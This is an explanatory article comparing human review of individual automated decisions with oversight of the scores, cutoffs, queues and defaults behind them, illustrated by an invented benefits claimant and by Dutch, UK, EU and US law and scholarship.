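# Human Review of Individual Automated Decisions versus Oversight of Thresholds and Defaults

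## Controlling single decisions or the settings behind them

Governments and companies use software to help decide who gets a benefit, a visa, a job interview or a visit from an inspector. Some of these systems apply fixed rules that programmers based on a law. Others apply a statistical model fitted to records of past cases. Agencies and legislators commonly reassure people that a person remains in control of both kinds, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

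In *case-by-case review*, often called having a "human in the loop", a person examines the software's output about one individual and can change it, either before it takes effect or on appeal. *System-level oversight* is control over how people design, set and check the whole system, through written assessments, audits, public participation and repeated testing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between "real-time" oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on one patient, and "systemic" oversight, such as a designer watching results over many tasks and retraining the model when they drift.

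### One claim, from form to appeal

Marta is an invented claimant in an invented city whose system combines parts of real ones. She loses her job in March and applies online for income support. The form asks about her rent, household and bank account, and the software adds her earnings from tax records. A project team of officials and contractors chose those inputs three years before she applied. Real systems differ widely in their inputs. Amsterdam's designers gave an experimental welfare model 15 inputs, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. For Rotterdam's model, Lighthouse Reports (2023) counted 315, including language skills, neighbourhood and caseworkers' subjective assessments.

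The software uses the inputs to compute a *score*, a number that a model gives a case. Here the score is the estimated probability that a claim is invalid, and Marta's is 0.63. The model's builders determined what that number means two years ago, when they chose which old files the model would learn from and what would count as an invalid claim. Amsterdam's builders used past investigations. More than half of those files had the label "investigation worthy", although caseworkers had been flagging only about 7 percent of the city's recipients, and the city admitted that the labelling left room for subjective interpretation. A new applicant's score therefore reflects judgments that earlier caseworkers made about other people.

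The *threshold*, or *cutoff*, is the score at which the agency treats a case differently, for instance by refusing it, flagging it or sending it for review. Marta's city uses 0.60, which the head of the benefits department picked in January, partly based on how many investigators the budget would cover. Amsterdam's cutoff was 0.56. Rotterdam had no fixed number, and between 2017 and 2021 its officials ranked every recipient by score and referred the top tenth, so a person could be referred simply because other people's scores fell.

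Marta's claim is correct, so she is a *false positive*, a case the system wrongly flags. A neighbour who hid some income and scored 0.41 is a *false negative*, a case it wrongly leaves unflagged. A higher cutoff might have spared Marta, but it would also have let through more people like the neighbour.

The next setting is the *queue*, the order and category in which cases reach officials, which determines how soon and how closely anyone looks at them. An operations manager wrote the city's queue rules last autumn. Flagged claims from first-time applicants, such as Marta, go to the investigators, who are six weeks behind. Other flagged claims go to a clerk who phones the applicant within two days.

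From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch Executive Agency for Education (DUO) checked whether students who received the higher grant for living away from their parents actually lived away from them. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes the simple rule that gave each student between 0 and 180 points based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. The agency sorted the points into six risk categories, and human analysts then followed instructions on whom to investigate.

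Marta's file reaches an investigator with the software's recommendation already filled in: withhold payment, ask for six months of bank statements, and refuse the claim if they do not arrive within 14 days. That is a *default*, the outcome that takes effect, or that the software recommends, unless someone acts to change it. The city's lawyers and programmers agreed on it when they built the software. Under this default, the city loses nothing from a delay, but Marta may be unable to pay her rent. A default can also favour the claimant. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores requests for advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first Universal Credit benefit. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a DWP fairness assessment, reports that the department automatically approves requests that no fraud control rates high-risk.

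In May the investigator opens the file, the first person to read it. She can follow the recommendation or make an *override*, a decision to depart from it. She has forty files to clear that day and, like anyone in her position, is prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation with less checking than the case needs. DWP has arranged its reviews to reduce human bias. According to the official record of its *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the employee reviewing a request receives no risk rating, does not learn that the model referred it, and gets a mixture of high-risk requests and others from a control group. Managers made that arrangement before any reviewer opened a file, so the quality of case-by-case review depends partly on settings.

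Marta's statements arrive late, and the investigator refuses the claim. She appeals, and in August an appeals officer reads the statements and restores her money with arrears. Legislators created her right to appeal decades before the city bought any software, and the procedure makes no special provision for software. UK claimants also appeal decisions on advances in the ordinary way. The appeals officer can change the outcome for Marta, but the cutoff stays at 0.60, and the officer may not know that there is one.

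To change a setting, someone has to look at many claims together. An *impact assessment* is a written analysis of a system's expected effects, which an agency makes before using the system and sometimes updates. An *audit* is an examination of a system's results or compliance against a stated standard, by insiders or outsiders. Holstege and colleagues audited DUO's rule against the standard that students with and without a non-European migration background should be equally likely to be rated high-risk. They had no data on individual students' origins, so they used software to group the 2014 students by how the rule treated them. The rule rated 50 percent of students in one group high-risk, compared with 3 and 19 percent in the other two. An estimated 41 percent of the first group had a non-European migration background, compared with 10 and 17 percent of the others.

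*Revalidation* means repeatedly testing, on recent data, whether a system and its thresholds still perform as claimed. DWP's fairness assessment is close to revalidation. The department found that the model referred people in some age groups more often than the comparison group, even though those referrals were correct less often. It decided to retrain the model and keep using it in the meantime.

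### How discretion moved away from the counter

Marta's investigator has little discretion, meaning freedom to choose what to do within the rules. Officials in her position once had a great deal, and the political scientist Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is the classic account of how they used it. It covers teachers, police officers, welfare workers, judges and others who deal with the public directly and have substantial discretion. Lipsky argues that they make policy, both through their wide discretion over individual people and because their decisions add up to what the agency actually does, whatever the legislature wrote. They also have too many clients and too little time, so they invent shortcuts and handle people by category. Some shortcuts are benign, but the worst turn into favouritism and stereotyping. Lipsky did not expect rules to remove this discretion, partly because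 the situations are too complicated to reduce to fixed procedures and partly because the public wants compassion from its officials as well as impartiality.

One of his examples suggests how hard it was to govern such officials through settings alone. In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to racially integrate its housing projects, adopted a new waiting-list rule. Staff were to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and anyone who refused those offers went back to the bottom of the list. Many employees wanted to keep favouring their traditional clients, the elderly, poor whites who lived in the better projects. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies. Other people's files went missing, and project managers failed to report vacancies to the central office.

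Lipsky wrote in 1980 that society was not prepared to abandon decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats". *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) reported that some large agencies had largely done so. Its argument covers only "decision-making factories" that process thousands of similar cases under detailed law, and it leaves open whether teaching, nursing or policing would follow. In what the paper calls a street-level bureaucracy, case managers handle every case and computers only record data. In a screen-level bureaucracy, staff still play some part in single cases, but they work through templates and decision trees on a computer. In a system-level bureaucracy, no official takes part in routine cases, and the people who design the systems are central to the organisation.

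Dutch student grants went through this whole development. At first, officials at the State Student Grants Department decided whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough, and how much to pay. They knew most of the students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were getting on. They also gave girls less than boys, reasoning that girls could sew their own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for an education. From the mid-1960s computers took over storing data and printing decisions, and each automated step forced the agency to standardise the steps before it. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject the decision that the computer proposed, though they were still legally responsible for it. After a new Student Finance Act spelled out the assessment in detail in 1986, clerks typed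 in the forms and the computer made the decision. A person assessed the application only if the student lodged a formal objection. After a reorganisation around 1996 applicants increasingly entered their own data, and the clerks began to disappear too.

Bovens and Zouridis thought that software applied the law more faithfully than officials had, since it could not consider such things as whether someone had arrived by car. But they were concerned about who now held the discretion. They concluded that it had moved to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who turned statutes into decision trees and had to choose a definition for every vague term. The software for student grants, for example, contained a reading of the rules on travel expenses that the administrative court later rejected. They also feared rigidity. Before the Netherlands automated its speeding fines in 1990, a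 prosecutor could reduce the fine of a driver who proved that a traffic sign had been missing, but the law no longer allowed this afterwards.

Bovens and Zouridis proposed remedies for both the system and the single decision. Parliament should be able to check how an agency translates its laws into software, through a review before new rules take effect and through later supervision, perhaps by the national Audit Office or a separate authority. Panels of clients would help to refine the software. Citizens and interest groups should have online access to the decision trees and checklists, so that they could check a decision and challenge it in court. Hardship clauses would let citizens raise circumstances that the software ignores, and an agency could also guarantee that a staff member would assess a person's situation on request. These last two measures bring an official back into the single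 case.

Eighteen years later, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) reported in *Automated Discretion* that the shift had gone further. Computers made 77 percent of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and decided some 90 percent of the 11 million tax returns that people file each year. The software also selected which of the remaining cases went to an official, for instance by applying fraud-risk rules. Data analysts, who search the records for patterns and suggest whom to check, had also acquired discretion. The child benefit and tax systems had both grown by additions over many years, and not even the IT experts could isolate the decision rules from the rest of the process. This counts against the earlier hope for public access, because an agency has to identify its rules before it can publish them.

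The move is not complete everywhere. Zouridis and colleagues cite research by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that officials in such agencies kept some freedom of interpretation, which the technology only hid. Staff who still enter the data can adjust it to get the result they want. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of Canada's visa triage, likewise describes algorithms as shifting discretion across people and stages without eliminating it.

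Neither kind of control worked well in the DUO checks. The rule disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background for more than ten years before anyone noticed, even though human analysts evaluated cases between the score and the investigation. According to Erasmus Magazine's *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory fraud checks*, the analysts' manual evaluation increased the disadvantage. In 2024 the Dutch government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

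Dedyaev (2026) writes in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* that reviewers face a difficulty because a frontline official could soften a rule for one person, but softening a rule inside a system requires a redesign. Dedyaev also cites Green's survey of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, which found that such oversight often fails to give meaningful control.

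People disagree about whether human control does more good when an official decides one person's case or when someone sets the cutoffs, queues and defaults for everyone. Some think a person should decide each case, others would move control from single decisions to the system, and a third group would keep both.

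## The case for having a person decide each case

Much everyday support for human review comes from the hope that a person will catch the software's mistakes. The philosophers and lawyers who defend review most carefully argue mainly that whoever decides about a person owes that person certain treatment, and would still owe it if software made fewer mistakes than officials do.

### Judging a case on its own facts

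Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, examines what he calls individual justice, the idea that an official should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. The argument for it is that rules, and models fitted to old records, use a limited set of features and treat everyone who shares them alike. Marta's score of 0.63 means, at best, that about 63 in every 100 past claims resembling hers were invalid by the standard the builders used. The other 37 were valid, and the software has no further information to show whether Marta's claim is valid too, because it used everything it had on her to place her in that group.

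If honest claimants often send their bank statements late, the designers could add a question about the reason to the form. This would put Marta in a smaller, better-chosen group, but still a group, and someone had to think of the question before she applied. Suppose her statements were late because the bank froze her account after a thief used her card. Nobody drafting a form can list every such fact, so someone has to look at the case once it has arisen and decide whether an unforeseen fact should change the result. Binns argues that only human judgment can meaningfully do this. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, draws a similar contrast for judges who use predictive algorithms. The law has historically earned its credibility by carefully evaluating the individual, whereas a prediction gets its authority from patterns across a population.

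The weak point in Binns's argument is the word "only", because a current language model can read a letter about a frozen account and consider a fact that no designer listed. A defender of Binns can reply that the model still works from patterns in earlier text, but an experienced caseworker also relies on earlier cases, so it's not obvious that this distinguishes the two. The argument is stronger against software like that of Marta's city, which scores a fixed list of inputs and can't consider anything else.

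Binns himself raises two difficulties. Officials who are allowed to treat any case as special may treat similar people differently or discriminate, as the early Dutch grant officials did against girls. Agencies may also ration human judgment unfairly. In his 2020 talk *Human judgements in AI loops*, Binns asks how to avoid giving the privileged the benefit of human discretion while leaving the powerless to automated decisions. If Marta's city looked closely only at the claims of people who complained well, claimants with advisers would get most of the individual justice.

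### Being heard

Software does fairly well on one familiar account of the rule of law. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller wrote that laws should be general, public, laid down in advance, intelligible, consistent, practicable and stable, and that officials should follow them. An agency that published its decision tree and applied it identically to everyone would meet most of these requirements better than the Dutch grant officials of the 1960s did.

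In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, Waldron argues that lists of rule-of-law principles like Fuller's leave out much of what people want when they call for the rule of law. When people in Pakistan called for it, they were objecting to a government that had tried to fire a large group of judges. Advocates for the detainees at Guantanamo Bay wanted hearings where their clients could confront the evidence and argue for their freedom. Waldron therefore adds ten procedural requirements that a government must meet before imposing "any penalty, stigma, or serious loss" on anyone. They include an impartial tribunal, a legally trained and independent official, time and a lawyer to prepare the case, the chance to present evidence, reasons that respond to what the person argued, and some right of appeal.

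His justification is about dignity. An official deciding what to do about a dilapidated house needs only the facts about the house. Waldron argues that applying a rule to a human being also involves "paying attention to a point of view", because a human being can explain herself. *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, a review of one of his books in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes him describing a person's legal status today as that of "someone who can demand to be heard and taken into account". An agency that refuses Marta's claim without letting her answer treats her more like the house, and on this view it wrongs her even if the refusal is correct.

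Waldron particularly emphasizes the right to argue about what the law means as well as about the facts. Software designers must choose one fixed reading of each rule. A court rejected a mistaken reading in the Dutch student grant software, but courts can do this only if someone can bring the argument to them.

Waldron admits that argument in hearings makes the law less certain, while people who want to plan their lives need to know where they stand. He considers this tension largely unavoidable. Fuller, whom Waldron quotes, warned lawyers against their natural inclination to "judicialize" every function of government. Waldron's model is a court, and a benefits office that handles thousands of claims can't give every claimant a lawyer and a hearing. Marta's investigator never speaks to her, so Waldron's standard counts against much existing human review as well as automation.

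The argument shows that somebody must listen and respond, but not that the listener has to be human. If a program could read Marta's letter, reconsider the refusal and send her reasons that dealt with each point, a defender of human review would need a further argument.

### A judge who could be the defendant

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, base their case for human decision-makers on the relationship between the person who judges and the person the judgment affects. They do not rely on the claim that humans notice errors that machines miss, because they expect it to "wear thin as technology evolves".

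Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that in a democracy, the people who make decisions should be subject to such decisions themselves. Because citizens are equals, it should always be possible, in some meaningful sense, for the two sides to swap places, a condition they call role-reversibility. A judge who knows this decides with the thought that she could have been the person being judged. The condition also makes judgment a form of self-rule, they say, since members of the public are judging one another. Software can't go to prison or lose its rent money, so it fails the condition however accurate it becomes.

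Their main example is the criminal jury. They concede that role-reversibility wasn't, in any strong sense, the historical reason for juries, but think it explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons to keep it. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) extend the argument to mercy. They hold that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy, even in principle.

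Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends by other means. In that case, only human judges would need role-reversibility as a check. The disagreement is over whether being able to swap places has any value apart from its results. If its only purpose is to make judges careful and restrained, designers could try to build software with those qualities. But if citizens owe each other judges who could themselves be judged in the same way, no improvement to the software would meet that obligation.

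The argument is easier to accept for a jury than for a benefits office. A criminal verdict condemns someone, and jurors come from the same public as defendants. Marta's investigator could lose her own job and claim income support, so the roles are reversible in principle, but a tax inspector might never face some of the rules he applies. Officials can still show mercy in small ways, such as excusing a late bank statement, if they have the authority.

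### Someone to answer for the decision

The people who chose the software's settings in Marta's city can truthfully tell her that they made no decision about her. If nobody reviews her claim, she has no one to ask why the city refused it. A reviewer with the power to decide differently can give Marta reasons for the decision, and the reviewer's superiors can hold the reviewer to those reasons.

Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, connects this to a condition that the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracing. People should be able to trace what a system does back to someone who understands their role in it and can bear responsibility for the consequences. Crick, a scientific adviser to the UK government writing in a personal capacity, also cites work by Crootof and colleagues on the jobs that a human in the loop can have. Besides correcting errors, a person may be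 there to justify the decision, to be accountable for it, or to slow the process down.

Answerability can turn into scapegoating when the reviewer has no real power. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. It also describes Amazon's Baltimore warehouse. In 2018 a lawyer for the company wrote that its system tracked each worker's productivity and automatically generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that it fired people automatically and said that supervisors could override the process. About 300 full-time workers there lost their jobs for inefficiency in roughly a year, at a site with about 2,500. The power to override would make supervisors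 answerable only if they had the time and information to use it, so anyone who defends human review on grounds of answerability has to ask for more than a reviewer's signature.

### What a claimant loses without review

Suppose Marta's city abolished both the investigator and the appeals officer. The letter refusing her claim could still state her score, the cutoff and the missing documents, and more consistently than a tired official would. But no one would hear about the frozen account, because the system has no field for it, and no one would have to defend applying the 14-day limit to her. Marta got her money back by objecting, and under this system no one would consider her objection.

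A claimant might not know there was anything to object to. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them and their rights. Review on appeal therefore depends on whether claimants are notified, as well as on their energy and confidence.

The arguments also differ on when a person should step in. An appeal can provide individual justice and a person who answers for the decision, though Marta got these only after months without the money. Waldron is stricter and wants the hearing before the loss. European legislators have often required less. In Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), Schwemer and Koivisto point out that the EU's rules for online platforms let an automated first decision remove a post and require qualified staff only when the user complains. They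 doubt that later review can always repair the harm.

### When review counts in European law

The best-known legal version of this view is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that contains suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. These guarantees match the philosophical arguments quite closely, although they usually apply after the decision has been made.

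Read literally, the word "solely" in Article 22 would let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm". In their guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities reject that reading and say the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision. Courts have since had to decide what this means in practice.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that computes credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a negative assessment of her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that its clients, rather than SCHUFA, made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when the client "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether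 to make, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned that otherwise people could not get an explanation from either company, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not count as having made a decision.

So a decision can fall under Article 22 even when a person has the final say. The ruling concerned a score that one organisation passes to another, whereas Marta's city does its own scoring. It also set no numerical test for "draws strongly". Still, its reasoning is awkward for any office whose staff nearly always follow the score.

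In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud was little more than symbolic. Uber argued that members of a specialist risk team had examined the cases before deciding, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court rejected the argument because Uber had failed to show what qualifications and knowledge those employees had. Uber had the burden of showing that the review was real, and an account of its internal procedure wasn't enough.

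The Dutch data protection authority (AP) has tried to turn such rulings into guidance. Its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) draws on court decisions, European guidelines, scientific literature and its staff's experience. In 2026 the AP fined Uber €824,990,000 over fully automated decisions about drivers. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the case began with a complaint involving 171 French drivers. Uber's software suspended accounts when it detected suspected fraud, and permanently deactivated some drivers whose ratings stayed low. The AP found one breach in the automated decisions and another in Uber's failure to tell drivers about them. The AP says the violations have stopped. Uber is appealing, and says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge a deactivation.

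British legislators rewrote their version of Article 22 in 2025. They allowed more automated decisions, subject to safeguards, and defined a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". The Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed that phrase in its September 2026 report. Crick quotes the committee as saying that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

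The Joint Committee did not consider better reviewers sufficient. It complained that technology companies can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often worse placed to find the risks, and it called for an AI bill and a new regulator. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government's deadline for responding has passed without any commitments.

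### California and Colorado

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, applies a similar idea to employers, who may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. According to SmarterArticles, an employer who relies *primarily* on such a system must have a human reviewer corroborate the output with other information, such as personnel records, work product, peer reviews or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

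The duty to corroborate is more concrete than a duty to be "meaningful" because it requires the reviewer to find information besides the score. Its value depends on where that information comes from. For example, a supervisor who checks a low productivity score against a personnel file full of automatic productivity warnings learns very little.

The worker receives a written notice afterwards that gives a contact, and can request a description of the data the system used. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in October 2025, objecting to its broad notification duties. SB 947 no longer requires employers to tell workers in advance which systems they use. Penalties are at most $500 per violation, and only public authorities can enforce the act, so a worker who thinks the review was a sham can't sue under it.

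Colorado instead presumes that the software influenced the decision. The state's attorney general adopted rules for its new law on automated decisions, SB26-189, on November 19, 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the main provision on hiring. If a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the rules presume that it "materially" influenced the result.

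One example in the rules is a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at the AI scores. The presumption applies even to her because she saw the scores, though she can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. A manager who hires the first name on a ranked list can't rebut it. Relevant evidence includes showing that the reviewer independently analyzed substantial information other than the output, and had enough time, authority and expertise to do so. Past decisions that went against the software's output also help.

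This last kind of evidence is a little odd, because an employer with a very accurate tool may have few good reasons to override it and would then have less proof of independence than an employer with a poor one. The rules limit this problem by treating the evidence as one item among several. The presumption also affects applicants, because it determines whether the law covers the tool at all. An employer who proves that its manager really decided therefore also escapes the duties that come with coverage.

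Under the law, an employer must tell a rejected applicant within 30 days what role the tool played. If the applicant asks for a human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and complete the review within 45, without help from AI. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the rules were not yet final in early December 2026. A court order has also suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and businesses get 60 days to correct a violation.

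SB26-189 replaced SB24-205, a broader act that Colorado passed in 2024 but that never took effect. The new law keeps the older act's protections for individuals: notice, an explanation after an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong personal data, and human review. It requires human review where commercially reasonable, whereas the 2024 act required it where technically feasible. Legislators dropped the general duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, along with the requirements for risk-management programmes and regular impact assessments. A rejected job applicant in Colorado will be able to ask a person to look at her case again, but the act will not require the employer to assess how its tool treats applicants as a group.

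## The case for moving control from single decisions to the system

Supporters of system-level oversight would say that Colorado's legislators kept the less useful half of their 2024 act. A human review may help one rejected applicant, but the next thousand will face the same tool with the same settings. Few of these supporters want to abolish review, but they object to lawmakers relying on reviewers to make a system accurate and fair, because they think only the people who design and run it can do that.

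### Quality control in disability benefits

The case for overseeing the system as well as single decisions is older than machine scoring. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments, and many lawyers came to see hearings as the way to make benefit decisions accurate. But a hearing corrects one claim, and only if the claimant appeals. In *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974), the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued that hearings could not secure accuracy across a huge caseload, and that fair procedure also required agencies to manage the quality of their decisions.

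The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, applied the same thinking in its 1973 recommendation, *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits*. Because claimants often lack the money or help to pursue an appeal, ACUS recommended that agencies set standards for accuracy, timeliness and fairness, continuously measure their decisions against them, and use the results to improve. The statistics should identify the office, or even the official, whose work needs attention. ACUS also wanted agencies to find out whether a claimant's resources and social status affected the outcome.

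Mashaw (1980), in *How Much of What Quality?*, then asked how much an agency should spend on avoiding errors. An average disability claim was worth about $30,000 and cost less than $500 to decide. If every error wasted $30,000, making decisions one percentage point more accurate would justify spending 60 percent more on administration. Mashaw distrusted this calculation because money paid to the wrong person is not lost to society. The social cost of an error depends on how far the claimant is from the legal standard. Refusing someone who can't work at all is a terrible mistake. For a 55-year-old with high blood pressure and a bad back, who may be a borderline case, either answer does about as much good as harm.

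Mashaw thought that most claims reaching the agency's appeal judges were of this borderline kind. If so, the judges can hardly get them wrong, and a hearing mainly serves to make the outcome legitimate. He valued that legitimacy and thought an independent judge who deals with the claimant in person was well suited to providing it. But he expected checks on accuracy to achieve more at the earlier stages, where officials handle both easy and hard claims. His view that most appeals are borderline is an inference, and one of his own figures casts some doubt on it. Federal courts reversed or sent back nearly half of the refusals that claimants took to them. That may be because judges reasonably disagree about close cases, or because many of the refusals were wrong.

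Mashaw also examined when the agency should check awards. Its checkers looked at judges' awards only after payments had begun, when it was too late to correct them. In an example with invented numbers, he supposed that checking before payment would remove errors from 2 percent of 100,000 decisions a year, while checking afterwards would remove them from 1 percent. If payments last 60 months, the 1,000 additional corrections would prevent 60,000 months of wrong payments. Holding up a 5 percent sample for three months would cause 15,000 months of delay. A judge hearing one claim could not discover this difference, because it requires comparing procedures across the whole caseload.

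Quality control can also make decisions worse. If checkers examine only awards, officials have a reason to refuse doubtful claims. Mashaw cites federal checks on one group of state decisions that found 20 percent more errors in refusals than in awards. Marta's city would make this mistake if it judged its investigators by the invalid claims they caught and never sampled the claims they refused.

In 1974 Mashaw expected courts to police such failings. By 1980 he was less sure, and sketched a "super-bureau", independent of any one programme, that would monitor agencies and hear complaints about how a system worked rather than about single refusals. His book *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983) argues that accurate and economical administration is itself a kind of justice. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* defends the courts' involvement, although federal courts review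 only about 3 percent of the decisions by Social Security's judges.

The legal scholar William Simon later made a more general argument in *The Organizational Premises of Administrative Law*. According to its abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Organisational Law* (2013), American administrative law still assumes an agency that gets its legitimacy from prior authorisation and finds its errors when someone complains. Many programmes since the 1970s have instead sought legitimacy by exposing their performance to public oversight. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) similarly argue in *The New Due Process* that a guarantee of notice, a hearing and an appeal is a poor fit for most cases in civil courts, which now set a bank, debt buyer, corporate landlord or government agency, nearly always with a lawyer, against an individual.

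### Green's survey of 41 policies

Mashaw wrote about officials and judges who decided claims themselves. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) makes a similar argument about officials who check software. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on how people should oversee government algorithms. He defines human oversight as a person's judgment at the moment the software makes a particular prediction, which is a form of case-by-case review.

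Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that agencies make "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does, and twelve of these let people ask for human intervention afterwards. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion. Canada's directive on automated decisions, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when the impact is high. The other seven require "meaningful" human input. They don't define the term precisely, but broadly expect reviewers to be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works, and weigh all the other relevant information.

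These counts don't show how common each approach is worldwide. Green searched for recent laws and added documents about criminal risk scores and a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, because those tools were controversial. All ten added documents are among the fourteen that emphasise discretion.

Green argues that reviewers mostly can't do what these policies expect. Even officials with real discretion often follow bad advice and reject good advice, and he finds that explanations and training help less than lawmakers hope. He draws on experiments and field studies, and reports an exception in Allegheny County, where an evaluation found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

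Green's other main objection is that the policies reassure people who ought to be worried. An agency can point to the official who has the last word instead of defending a poor tool. Green says the agency should improve a tool that needs frequent overrides, or stop using it. If the tool ignores something that matters to the decision, the agency should build that in or stop using the tool. Binns would reply that an agency cannot build in facts nobody foresaw, such as Marta's frozen bank account.

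Review can also shift blame down the hierarchy. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" after the public became concerned. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they chose to deploy a system that the chief admitted was wrong 96 percent of the time.

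### A score that may inform but not decide

Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis challenged his Wisconsin sentence because the judge had seen his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested in the next two years. The state's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores if they kept their discretion and did not let a score determine the sentence. It also required the scores to come with a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the lower court would have imposed the same one without COMPAS.

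Green considers this reasoning circular. If a score may only accompany sentences that judges would have reached anyway, nobody needs it. If it is supposed to improve sentences, it has to change some of them, and then the court must ask whether COMPAS is good enough to do that. He thinks the court should have examined that question directly and, if it wasn't satisfied, kept the scores away from judges.

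Even a few extra months in prison call for a reliable score. A defender of the ruling could say that the court only wanted to stop a score from outweighing everything else. That is a coherent rule, but the score might still add or remove a few months. The list of concerns doesn't help much either, because a judge who reads that COMPAS may be inaccurate or biased doesn't learn whether it is wrong about the defendant in front of her.

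### Institutional oversight

Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency has to justify an algorithm in writing and then win public approval before using it. He rejects simply removing reviewers and letting algorithms run, but he doesn't want governments to give up algorithms altogether either.

The written justification begins with whether the agency should use the algorithm at all. Green wants outright bans on some uses, such as facial recognition by police, because he thinks greater accuracy would not cure their injustice. For other uses, the agency would assess how much the decision depends on discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthy here has nothing to do with whether officials happen to trust it. Rigorous tests on the actual task must show that it predicts accurately and fairly, its code and training data must be open to scrutiny, and the standard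 rises with the stakes. He combines the two assessments in a table:

| | Low need for discretion | High need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide; software helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People alone decide |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Software decides all or most cases | People decide; software helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

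People make most or all of the decisions in three of the four cells. Marta's claim seems to belong in the top-left cell. Comparing her income with a limit takes little discretion, but the model learned from old files whose labels reflect earlier caseworkers' opinions. Investigators should therefore decide, and the city should give them the score only if research shows it helps. Her frozen account complicates this, because someone has to judge whether it excuses a late statement. The table sorts types of decisions, and one type can include both routine claims and claims like hers. Green acknowledges that many situations won't fit neatly.

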